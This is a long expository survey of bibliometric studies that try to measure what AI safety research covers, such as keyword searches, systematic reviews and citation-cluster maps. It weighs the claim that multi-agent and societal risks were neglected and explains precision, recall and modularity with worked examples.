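# Counting what AI safety research is about: keyword, clustering and classifier studies of papers and forum posts

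## The claim that safety research neglected some risks, and what a count can test

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian, for example, and far more capable systems could end human life. A large part of the field works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Researchers publish their work in conference papers, preprints and reports, but some of it appears only in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. Several groups have sorted large collections of these documents by topic, but they disagree about how large the field is.

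One reason to count what safety research is about is a long-running complaint that the field neglected some risks. A familiar picture of AI risk is a single machine, far more capable than any human, that pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, until nothing of value to people remains. According to the complaint, this picture led researchers to neglect the risks that arise when many AI systems interact and the risks in how society responds to AI. Published versions of the complaint are each narrower than this and concern different literatures.

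### Who made the charge

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that policy analysts had come to sort AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third perspective, which they called structural, on how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Their example is the European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but still disputed reading, this helped bring on the First World War, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, since a state that fears losing its ability to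 retaliate has a reason to escalate first.

A year later Dafoe and a group of co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, considered AI research as a whole in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). They distinguished "vertical" problems, in which a human has priority over a machine that serves them, from "horizontal" ones, in which several parties have preferences that all count. They argued that because alignment is a vertical problem, alignment researchers give relatively little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. Unusually for this debate, they also provided numbers. Using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", they sorted multi-agent papers by whether the agents' interests coincide, partly conflict or conflict completely. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, around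 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on complete conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They call the sorting a rough proxy. It also covers only citations to multi-agent work, so it cannot show how much safety research dealt with several agents.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made the sharpest version of this claim on the Alignment Forum itself. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) complains that alignment work usually concerns one human and one AI system, which he calls "single/single", and says that solving this case would not keep humanity safe. Critch thinks most of the danger comes from the complexity of many systems and many people acting on one another. He calculates that if an operation, such as one AI system interacting with another, happens a million times, being just 55% sure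 that none ends in catastrophe requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. He also calls most alignment work unhelpful to survival, arguing that it speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and leaves less time for treaties.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with more than forty authors, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the claim of neglect to the era of language-model agents. They call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and sort the failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). To support "understudied", they review earlier surveys, most of which cover the robustness, interpretability or alignment of an individual system. The review gives a fair impression from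 people who know the literature, but it doesn't measure how much research addresses multi-agent risks.

### The replies

Much of the pushback was that aligning one system has to come first. In the comments under Critch's post, a reader, Nisan, pointed out that some of the social tools Critch wants require solving the single/single problem first, since an AI system can hardly help two people draw up a contract under a third person's policy if nobody can build a system that does what a person wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that organizations can use the same techniques as individuals. Firms and governments would use aligned systems, and those systems could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that better institutions matter a great deal but doubted that computer scientists are the best people to build them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed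 mainly about the size of the risks, because he was far more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not by itself make a society healthier, and may bring on the destructive outcome faster. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues bears on part of this claim. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American driving rules, where drivers pull right for an ambulance, and one on Indian rules, where they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialized models. Each model followed the rules it was trained on, and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. Because the experimenters deliberately chose conventions that clash, the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would.

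The other common reply is that the supposedly missing work exists under other names. The critics themselves supply much of the evidence for this. Dafoe and colleagues trace research on interacting artificial agents back to the 1970s, through work on auctions, negotiation, disaster response and voting, and say that cooperative AI draws on existing fields. Hammond and colleagues remark that a growing number of proposals for safer AI are "implicitly multi-agent". On society's response to AI, Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company, observed that regulators already control such companies through paper trails and audits, and that the same measures could apply to AI developers without any technical advance. If he is right, a good part of the research on that response belongs in law and public administration, which a search of machine learning conferences would miss.

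### Three claims in one

The complaint combines three claims: researchers published little on these risks, they published too little, and the maximizer picture was the reason. A reader can accept any of these claims without accepting the next.

A count can directly test only whether researchers published little. Judging whether they published too little also requires a view of how much they should have published, which depends on things a count doesn't measure. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who replied to Critch, listed several, including how fast each kind of work would advance anyway, how hard each is, whether one must wait for the other, and how bad the outcome would be if single systems were aligned and society was not. Critch's own scores show how much the volume of research can differ from its adequacy. He rated ten research areas for neglect, which he defined as technical progress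 relative to what he thinks is needed, explicitly excluding "buzz". He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a neglect score of 4 out of 10 for 2020 and forecast 0 for 2030, but rated it only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. A large increase in papers on it would therefore refute the claim that little was published without resolving Critch's complaint.

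The causal claim is the weakest, because the critics themselves give other explanations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the habit of dividing risks into misuse and accidents. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that games of pure conflict drew attention because they are mathematically tractable. Hammond and colleagues note that multi-agent deployments were still rare in early 2025 and that even single agents pose plenty of unsolved problems. The closest match to the maximizer explanation is in a review of Critch's post by a forum member called Raemon, who contrasted Critch with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work on AI risk. As Raemon understood it, MIRI expected the first developer of human-level AI to gain an overwhelming advantage, and thought dealing with existing institutions was largely a waste of time, apparently because bad incentives keep them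 inadequate. Raemon labelled this a rough guess. One detail in Critch's table also fits the explanation badly, because it suggests that the theory closest to the lone-agent picture was itself short of people, at least by Critch's standard. Agent foundations, the theory of idealized rational agents, has the highest neglect score for 2020, at 8 out of 10, and Critch thought around half of all progress in it came from MIRI's small staff.

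To properly test whether the maximizer picture led researchers to neglect interacting systems, one would need interviews, funding records or a comparison with researchers who never held that picture. If those researchers wrote equally little about interacting systems, the picture was probably not the cause.

### Four topic groups

Even the narrow question of volume needs definitions, and the hard part is the papers near the edges.

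*Multi-agent safety* is research on risks that arise from the interaction of several AI systems. Hammond and colleagues give a usable rule, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. David Manheim's 2019 paper on how multi-agent systems fail, which they name as the work most similar to their own, clearly belongs. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, is a borderline case because it proposes that two AI systems argue while a human judges, but its purpose is to supervise a capable system, a problem that exists even with only one. A study of whether the two debaters might collude would count as multi-agent safety.

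*Cooperative AI* is research on how AI systems and people can reach mutually beneficial outcomes when their interests partly conflict. A clear example from Critch's reading lists is *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), about games in which what benefits the individual harms the group. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (2016) is a doubtful example because it concerns a robot that tries to learn and serve one human's goals, so the two share a single interest. A search for "cooperative" would select this paper, even though Dafoe and colleagues treat pure common interest as an edge case and place alignment largely outside their field.

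*Misuse research* studies harm that people cause deliberately with AI systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, clearly fits this category. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Erik Jones and colleagues, is harder to place. The attacker it describes gets a harmful result by combining models that are each safe alone, which is misuse, but Hammond and colleagues also discuss the problem as a multi-agent risk. A study that allows only one label per paper has to drop one of these categories. Allowing several labels keeps both, but then the categories' shares can't be added together. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse.

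*Societal research* covers AI's effects on groups, institutions and politics, including governance and structural risk. Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-loop* (2018), on the rules a society might expect its algorithms to obey, clearly belongs here. Thomas Dietterich's *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018) could count as societal or technical. Critch files it under robustness, a technical topic, while admitting that it is not really about robustness. This group is the most loosely defined of the four because it includes structural risk. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries and would overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, a paper on the fatal Uber crash of 2018 could reasonably count as accident research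 or as societal research. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount it, the self-driving car detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars.

### Corpus, share, precision and recall

A corpus is the set of documents a study counts, such as all papers accepted at certain conferences. A share is the number of documents on a topic divided by the number in a stated reference set, which may be the whole corpus or part of it. The choice of reference set matters because the critics complain about different sets: Zwetsloot and Dafoe about policy analysis, Dafoe and colleagues about AI research in general, and Critch about alignment work.

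In an invented corpus of 1,000 AI papers, 200 are on safety, and 20 of those really concern multi-agent safety. The topic makes up 10% of the safety papers and 2% of the corpus. Both figures are correct, and a headline could use either.

Nobody knows the true 20 in advance, so a study needs a way of selecting them. Say it searches the 200 safety papers for the phrase "multi-agent" and gets 30, of which 12 belong to the topic. Precision is the fraction of selected documents that belong, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the fraction of the topic's documents that the search selected, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The raw count gives a share of 30/200, or 15%, half as much again as the truth. With both error rates in hand one can repair it:

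true number = number selected × precision ÷ recall = 30 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 20

When precision and recall are equal, false positives and false negatives cancel out, so the total is correct even if many papers are misclassified.

Trends are easier to misread. Suppose that a year later the field again produces 200 safety papers with 20 on the topic, but "multi-agent" has become fashionable and 18 of the 20 papers now use it, so recall rises to 90%. If precision stays at 40%, the search selects 45 papers and the measured share rises from 15% to 22.5%, even though the amount of research on the topic has not changed.

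Someone can check precision by reading a sample of the selected papers, but checking recall takes much more reading. In the first year of the example, the search left out 170 papers, 8 of which it should have selected, so a reader would have to go through about 21 papers to find each missed one.

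## Keyword searches and systematic reviews

The simplest way to count research on a topic is to search for its vocabulary. A keyword query selects every document whose title or abstract contains a word or phrase from a list. Researchers usually combine several lists with AND and OR, so that a paper must contain, for example, both a term for AI and a term for safety. A keyword count is the number of matching documents. In a systematic review, researchers then read these documents, discard the irrelevant ones under written rules and label the rest.

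### How papers enter and leave the count

A keyword search or systematic review starts with the choice of a database. Scopus and Web of Science index mostly peer-reviewed papers from many disciplines. Google Scholar also covers preprints, but the quality of what it indexes is very uneven. Neither Scopus nor Web of Science covers Alignment Forum posts, so searching them will miss Critch's essay, for example, whatever the keywords.

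An asterisk in the query stands for any ending, so align* matches both "aligned" and "alignment". Searching a second database adds papers but also duplicates, which researchers remove. They then screen the remaining papers by reading the titles and abstracts, and usually the full text of those that pass. Many also "snowball" by checking the bibliographies of relevant papers for others that the query missed. Finally, they code the papers by giving each one or more labels, which they either develop as they read (inductive coding) or fix beforehand (deductive coding).

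For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus for papers on value alignment, meaning alignment with human values. The phrase also matched irrelevant papers in engineering and mathematics, so they kept only papers tagged as computer science. The early results convinced them that multi-agent systems and virtue ethics were relevant, so they ran another search with keywords on those topics. In all, they found 734 papers and kept 128. They then inspected 75 papers from the bibliographies of those 128 and added 44.

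The 44 additions make up about a quarter of the 172 papers then in the review, so the search and its filters had found at most about three quarters of the relevant papers. The real share is probably lower, because McKinlay and colleagues did not search the bibliographies of the 44.

A last round of screening cut the 172 papers to 85. It favoured papers on implementation over papers on AI governance, which McKinlay and colleagues left for another analysis. That suited their purpose, but an estimate of the share of societal research based on these 85 papers would be very low because the screening removed such work.

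### One query per subfield

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early count without any screening. They ran thirteen queries, one per topic, in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for publications from 1985 to 2019. The query for AI policy was "AI policy" OR "AI governance". The one for AI ethics was longer and included "machine ethics", "friendly AI" and the combination of "superintelligence" and "risk". All the queries except the privacy one searched every field of a record, so a passing mention could produce a hit.

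Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries in Scopus until precision, which they call purity, was about 90% in a sample of results, then used the same queries in the other two databases. Tuning for precision alone also removes relevant papers, because the easiest way to exclude false hits is to require more search words, and some relevant papers don't contain them. It can also exclude whole topics, as when Juric and colleagues dropped verifiability because no query for it was precise enough. They had no query for multi-agent safety or misuse, so their count doesn't measure research on either.

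They report yearly curves for each topic but no overall total. The collection apparently held more than 3,000 documents, since 3,052 carried the keyword "machine learning". Interpretability, research on how a model reaches its outputs, contributed most to the field's growth. Value alignment and safe exploration (preventing disasters while a system learns by trial and error) grew strongly from a small base. Reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, got much less attention. Work on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003, but no significant amount of work on AI policy appeared until 2018.

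Much of this literature has little to do with the concerns of Critch or Hammond and colleagues. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), and popular keywords included decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). A paper on a readable decision tree for forecasting is about interpretability, so it counts toward the 90%. Whether it is also about AI safety depends on the definition, which a purity check can't determine.

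The best-known finding of Juric and colleagues is "a severe lack" of concrete policy suggestions. They found too few policy papers for a ranking of journals to make sense, but their data don't establish that the papers lacked concrete suggestions. Their query selects any paper that mentions AI policy or governance, whether or not it proposes anything, and they say they did not read all the papers. The finding is better understood as the judgment of three researchers who knew the literature in early 2020. Even the sudden growth from 2018 could partly reflect a change in vocabulary, because the query would miss a legal paper on liability for automated decisions unless it used one of the two phrases.

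### A systematic review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, did read the papers. They searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords in Scopus and Web of Science on November 1, 2023, with a query that had three parts:

(terms for AI) AND (safe* OR robust* OR align*) AND (terms for a stage in a system's life)

The AI terms included "AGI", "artificial intelligence" and "reinforcement learning". The life-stage terms ranged from "design" and "train*" through "deploy*" to "delet*". This last part of the search probably excluded few papers, because it also included "system", "model*" and "data*", and most machine learning abstracts contain at least one of those. The middle part mostly determined what counted as safety.

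After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers from the databases and another 117 from snowballing, which started from 11 influential papers. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers too specific to one application. That left 383, or about 14% of the total. They read each of these in full, added their own keywords to the ones its authors had chosen, and grouped the papers by the risk they address. They built on a classification from DeepMind and ended with eight types, which the table lists from most to least frequent.

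| Risk type | What the papers address |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors caused by mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Opaque models, privacy violations, ethical violations |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that diverge from human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Harmful actions by a system that learns by trial and error |
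| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone manipulates to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behavior | Self-modification, resistance to correction, existential risk |

Safe reinforcement learning is prominent in the review, both in the terms that stand out in the abstracts and in the methods that researchers propose. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction explicitly address human extinction. She uses this to argue against equating AI safety with preventing extinction.

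For peer-reviewed work, the argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size depends heavily on one search term, robust*. In statistics and machine learning, a "robust" method is one that tolerates noisy data, so the term will retrieve many papers on noise and outliers, the category that ranked first. Requiring a safety motive should have removed some of these papers, but a map of the terms in the 383 abstracts still has a cluster on classifiers such as support vector machines and random forests. The choice of databases also biases the result in the same direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums where some communities do much of their discussion of AI safety, and work on extinction is probably more common there.

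None of the eight types is multi-agent or societal, and the review reports no count for either. It lists multi-agent reinforcement learning as one of several lines of work on training safer agents, citing three papers as examples. It puts papers on responsible deployment and on legal personhood for AI systems in a category for philosophical research. The biggest cluster in the map of terms covers humans, health, society, trust and accountability, but this isn't evidence that a large share of the papers is societal, because the map groups words, not papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh interpret this cluster as the motivations behind the research. An abstract that begins with the benefits of AI for society and then proposes a new training algorithm would add to it.

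In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) kept the 383 papers from their earlier study and added 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of 35 laboratories and institutes, up to July 2025. This changed the ranking. Among the 1,780 papers, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most frequent risk type. The new list of 56 specific risks includes conflicts of goals between several agents. "Accumulative systemic risks" were among the most frequent specific risks in the category for lack of monitoring. Both safety and ethics papers were now concerned with inadequate governance, on which Juric and colleagues had found little.

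Changes in the sources and the coding account for part of this difference. The added sources include the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose papers will naturally concern cooperation and governance. In the new coding, one of the two researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, with up to three labels each, whereas the earlier review used the full text. Some of the difference surely reflects a real change in the field, since the new corpus also covers almost two more years, but the published rankings do not separate that change from the effects of the new sources and coding.

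### Searching whole conference proceedings

Neither review gives the share of all AI research that concerns safety, because neither counts the papers outside its search. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) avoided this problem by collecting complete conference proceedings from 2022 to 2025, then searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They covered the leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). About 600 papers (9%) concerned AI safety in 2022, and over 2,000 (12%) did in 2025.

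The number of safety papers more than tripled, but their share rose by only a third because the conferences grew quickly too. The share of papers on generative AI rose much faster, from about 15% to about 50%. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, about 15% of papers were about safety.

Chalkidis and Søgaard print their keywords in an appendix. A paper counts as safety research if it matches the general list or the list for any specific area. The table lists the areas in order of size, and the two largest are much larger than the others.

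| Area | Keywords |
|---|---|
| General safety | safe, harm, threat, risk, red teaming, adversarial attack, jailbreak |
| Information hazards | factual, truthful, honest, misinformation, disinformation, fake news, fact checking |
| Discrimination and hate speech | toxic, derogatory, hate; fairness, representation, group parity, bbq (a bias test) |
| Malicious uses | csam (child sexual abuse material), children, minors; cyber; cbrn (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), chemical, terrorism, terrorists, radiological, nuclear |
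| Harmful or inappropriate content | violence, abuse, harassment; sexual, explicit, porn; illegal, crime, unlawful |
| Cognitive and mental health | mental, psychological, emotional, well-being; cognition, cognitive; offload, deskill, skill degradation; addiction, over-reliance, addictive, dopamine, dependence |

For generative AI they used "llms", "language models", "vlms", "reasoning models", "generative ai", "chatgpt", "claude" and "llama".

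Several of these words would produce false matches in a search of conference papers. "Representation" is part of the name of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and usually refers to how a model encodes data. "Explicit" and "dependence" are common mathematical terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard developed the lists mainly on AI companies' technical documents, where they checked each match by hand. The proceedings were too large for that, so they switched to narrower terms, such as "child abuse" in place of "child", and adjusted them after looking at the results. The appendix gives only examples of the narrower terms. Some must have been much narrower than the original words, because the search found only 10 papers on cognitive and mental health in 2025, and "emotional" alone would match more than that at the language conferences.

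This makes the 9% and 12% hard to check. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they care more about general trends than precise numbers, but new vocabulary can distort a trend, as "multi-agent" did in the invented corpus. "Jailbreak" became common only after chatbots did, which would exaggerate the growth. "Risk" could cause the opposite error, because it is a standard term in learning theory for a model's expected error. If the word stayed in the search, it probably produced more false hits in 2022, when papers on language models made up less of the proceedings, and the real growth would then be larger than measured.

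The definition of safety affects the 12% figure more than either error does. Work on the factual accuracy of chatbots counts as safety, and information hazards are one of the two largest areas. But the lists contain no term for interpretability, governance or multiple interacting agents, so a paper on collusion between AI systems would count only if it also used a word such as "risk" or "harm". Chalkidis and Søgaard also left out socioeconomic and environmental risks, saying they did not mean to cover every area. The 12% therefore includes much work that Critch would not call safety research and misses some of the work he thought the field lacked.

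### What the word "alignment" retrieves

"Alignment" is the central term of much safety research, but the three counts differ in how they use it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept any word that begins with "align". Juric and colleagues accept only "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and only if "artificial" and "ethics" also occur. Chalkidis and Søgaard's lists do not include the word.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2016 paper about a robot that learns one human's goals, shows how the choice of search terms can determine whether a relevant paper is found. Its abstract formally defines the value alignment problem but contains neither "safe" nor "robust". Without align*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query would miss it, and only snowballing could find it, though they in fact used it as one of their 11 starting papers. Juric and colleagues' query would match it only if "ethics"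 appeared elsewhere in the record, since the word isn't in the abstract. Chalkidis and Søgaard's general list would match it, but only because the abstract contains the word "risks".

Including the word also produces false hits, especially in language research, where "alignment" has long meant pairing the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL's online archive. To reduce false hits, they required at least two terms from a list that included "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences". They dropped "norm", which also names a measure of a vector's length, because it produced too many irrelevant matches.

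The two-word rule selected 1,089 abstracts, but many were not about AI alignment. For instance, a translation paper that aligns words and reports a numerical value would match. Dönmez and Falenska used an algorithm to group the abstracts by topic and removed groups that were clearly about something else, such as medical texts or code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of these papers and found that 497 were about AI alignment. The final corpus consisted of the 281 that dealt with text and with the social side of alignment.

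If the removed groups contained no relevant papers, the original search had a precision of 46% (497 of 1,089). By the keyword count alone, alignment would make up 2.9% of the archive's abstracts, compared with 1.3% after the reading. The 1.3% is a minimum, because nobody read the roughly 36,000 abstracts with fewer than two of the keywords.

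## Citation clusters in CSET's Map of Science

A paper on AI safety may contain none of the keywords a researcher searches for, but it will nearly always cite earlier work on the same problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used citations to build its Map of Science, which divides about 105 million publications into clusters. Papers in a cluster cite each other more than they cite papers outside it. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used the map to find which parts of AI research include safety work and how much of it there is.

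### How the map forms its clusters

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues built the clusters from four merged databases of scholarly literature, one of them Chinese. They started with about 55 million articles that both cite and are cited by at least one other article, with 1.4 billion citation links between them. They then used the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups in networks, to search for the division with the highest modularity, a measure of how far the links inside clusters exceed what chance would produce.

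In a small invented example, ten papers have 20 citation links between them, and 18 of these fall inside one of two equal groups. If the same papers cited each other at random, about half of the links would fall inside a group, so the modularity of this division is:

18/20 − 1/2 = 0.4

If all ten papers were in one cluster, every link would fall inside it. That would also be true if the papers cited each other at random, so the modularity would be 1 − 1 = 0. Modularity therefore does not reward the algorithm for merging everything.

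A setting called resolution controls how finely the papers are divided. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one that gave an average cluster size closest to their target of several hundred papers. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moved its papers to whichever remaining cluster they shared the most links with. They assigned tens of millions of other papers, including new, uncited ones, in the same way. The final map had 126,915 clusters.

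These choices can break up small topics. If 40 papers on collusion between AI systems cited each other heavily, the procedure would dissolve their cluster and scatter them, perhaps among larger clusters on game theory or reinforcement learning. Large topics can also be split across clusters. As a check, Rahkovsky and colleagues took 1.6 million review articles and measured the share of each review's references that were in the same cluster as the review. The average in test runs was about 24%. Many of the other references are surely to background or methods from elsewhere, but anyone who treats a single cluster as a whole topic will probably miss a good part of it.

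### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya used "AI safety" to mean technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended AI behavior, which excludes legal, political and social research. They chose three areas within this field: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in certain circumstances. In reward learning, a system learns what its goal should be, often from people, instead of having a programmer specify it.

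They took their keywords from three overviews of the field. The robustness list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "fail-safe", and the interpretability list consisted of interpretab*, explainab* and "transparency". For reward learning, they used terms such as "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". They also used three general terms, "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "AI alignment". They left out "distributional shift", a standard term for conditions that change after training, because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning.

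A cluster qualified if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. The 5% threshold was set low to include clusters where most of the relevant papers use other words. The map used a text classifier to identify AI papers. According to CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*, the classifier was trained on arXiv preprints and treated four of arXiv's subject categories as AI, including multi-agent systems.

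Forty-two clusters passed both tests. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and rejected the clusters that were mainly about something else, such as visual navigation or electronic health records. One rejected cluster was about spelling correction, and had probably passed because "error correction" was among the robustness keywords. For each of the 13 remaining clusters, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and estimated what percentage of the cluster was relevant to its area. They chose the sample sizes to give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which requires at most about 96 papers per cluster. They then dropped the clusters in which less than 40% of the papers were relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in all.

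| Area | Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (6,154 papers) | 3735 | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| | 48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| | 83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability (5,004 papers) | 9891 | Techniques for interpreting models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
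| | 17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning (4,039 papers) | 5424 | Robots that learn from and collaborate with humans | 2,252 | 68% |
| | 24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback | 1,352 | 81% (appendix: 56%) |
| | 78510 | Humans who teach robots and give them feedback | 435 | 62% (appendix: 59%) |

Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance and adding the results gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 84% of the total. About 5,600 of them are on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and 2,900 on reward learning.

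The brief gives two different estimates for two of the reward learning clusters, and using the figures in its appendix lowers the total to about 12,400. The estimates for cluster 24156 differ by 25 points, which is probably too much for sampling error alone. The brief doesn't explain the gap, but it may reflect a change of mind about whether to count learning from demonstrations, where a robot watches a person do something and tries to copy it. Toner and Acharya call including this work a borderline decision, because much of it doesn't seem to aim at giving machines richer goals. That decision matters more than the discrepancy, because most of cluster 5424 is about learning from demonstrations and leaving the cluster out would remove about 1,500 relevant papers.

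The final step removed five clusters, which by the same calculation contained only about 530 relevant papers. Nobody knows how many more were in clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected by title or that never reached the list of 42. For example, they say that reward learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning may be in a cluster about deep reinforcement learning in general.

### A concentration on adversarial examples

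Cluster 3735 makes up 29% of the 15,197 papers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system fail. In one of the papers that introduced the idea, tiny changes to photographs of a school bus and a white dog led an image classifier to label both as ostriches. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and began to grow quickly around 2017. Reward learning had more older work and grew more steadily.

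Toner and Acharya hypothesize that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems within technical safety research, a much narrower complaint than Critch's. Their count supports only the claim that the topic was very large. To show that it drew researchers away from other problems, they would need to know what those researchers would otherwise have worked on.

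### Why the study gives no multi-agent, misuse or societal share

Toner and Acharya fixed their three technical areas in advance, and none of their 25 keywords names a multi-agent, misuse or societal topic. They say the three areas are not an exhaustive list. A cluster on multi-agent systems could easily have passed the 50% test, because the classifier counts such work as AI. But it would also have needed enough papers with terms such as "imitation learning" or "safe exploration", and a reader would then have had to judge it relevant to one of the three areas. The absence of such a cluster from the eight is therefore not evidence that the research was rare.

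Some of the eight clusters come close to the missing topics. The robustness clusters contain much work on deliberate attacks, but most of it concerns attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. The distinction is not sharp, since a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign could also hurt the passengers. The reward learning clusters include work on robots that collaborate with people. Most of these robots presumably share their user's goal, whereas cooperative AI concerns parties whose interests partly conflict.

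Cluster 54141, which Toner and Acharya noticed while exploring the map, shows a second obstacle that societal research faced. It has 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, including philosophical work on superintelligence, studies of public perceptions of AI and a little technical safety research. They estimate that 41% of the papers, or about 520, are relevant to AI safety. The cluster's most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues tried to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is third.

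Because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers, the main count excluded the cluster most openly concerned with AI risk, along with one of the best-known papers on technical safety. The same rule would probably exclude much research on governance. A paper on liability for AI accidents will mostly cite legal scholarship, so it is likely to land in a cluster of legal papers. Adding "AI governance" to the keywords would not help much without also dropping the 50% rule.

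### Less than 1% of AI research

Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers in the eight safety clusters with the papers in all clusters where more than half of the papers were AI papers. There were nearly 2,000 such clusters, with over 1.9 million papers. The safety clusters make up 0.8% of those papers, and Toner and Acharya conclude that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent of AI research overall". Counting only the relevant papers lowers the figure to about 0.7%.

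This estimate of safety's share of AI research is uncertain because both the numerator and the denominator depend on choices. The numerator covers three areas and misses any safety paper outside the eight clusters. The denominator includes small and inactive clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted only AI clusters with at least 20 papers in the most recent year, which left 600 clusters and about 1.03 million papers. The same 15,197 papers would be about 1.5% of that total. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the map, later used a trained classifier with a much broader definition of safety and reported a share of about 2% in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

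### What a different list of words finds

CSET recalculated the map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya's brief came out, and this regrouped the papers. The eight clusters they studied no longer exist in their original form, so Toner and Acharya give the most similar new cluster for each.

*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) searched the new map for research on trustworthy AI. It used 13 terms from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including "fairness", "privacy", "safety" and "accountability". About 322,000 papers, or 14% of the AI papers, contained at least one of these terms. Toney and Probasco then kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms, a much higher threshold than the earlier 5%. They read the titles of each cluster's central papers and judged all 18 clusters relevant, but did not estimate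 relevance from random samples.

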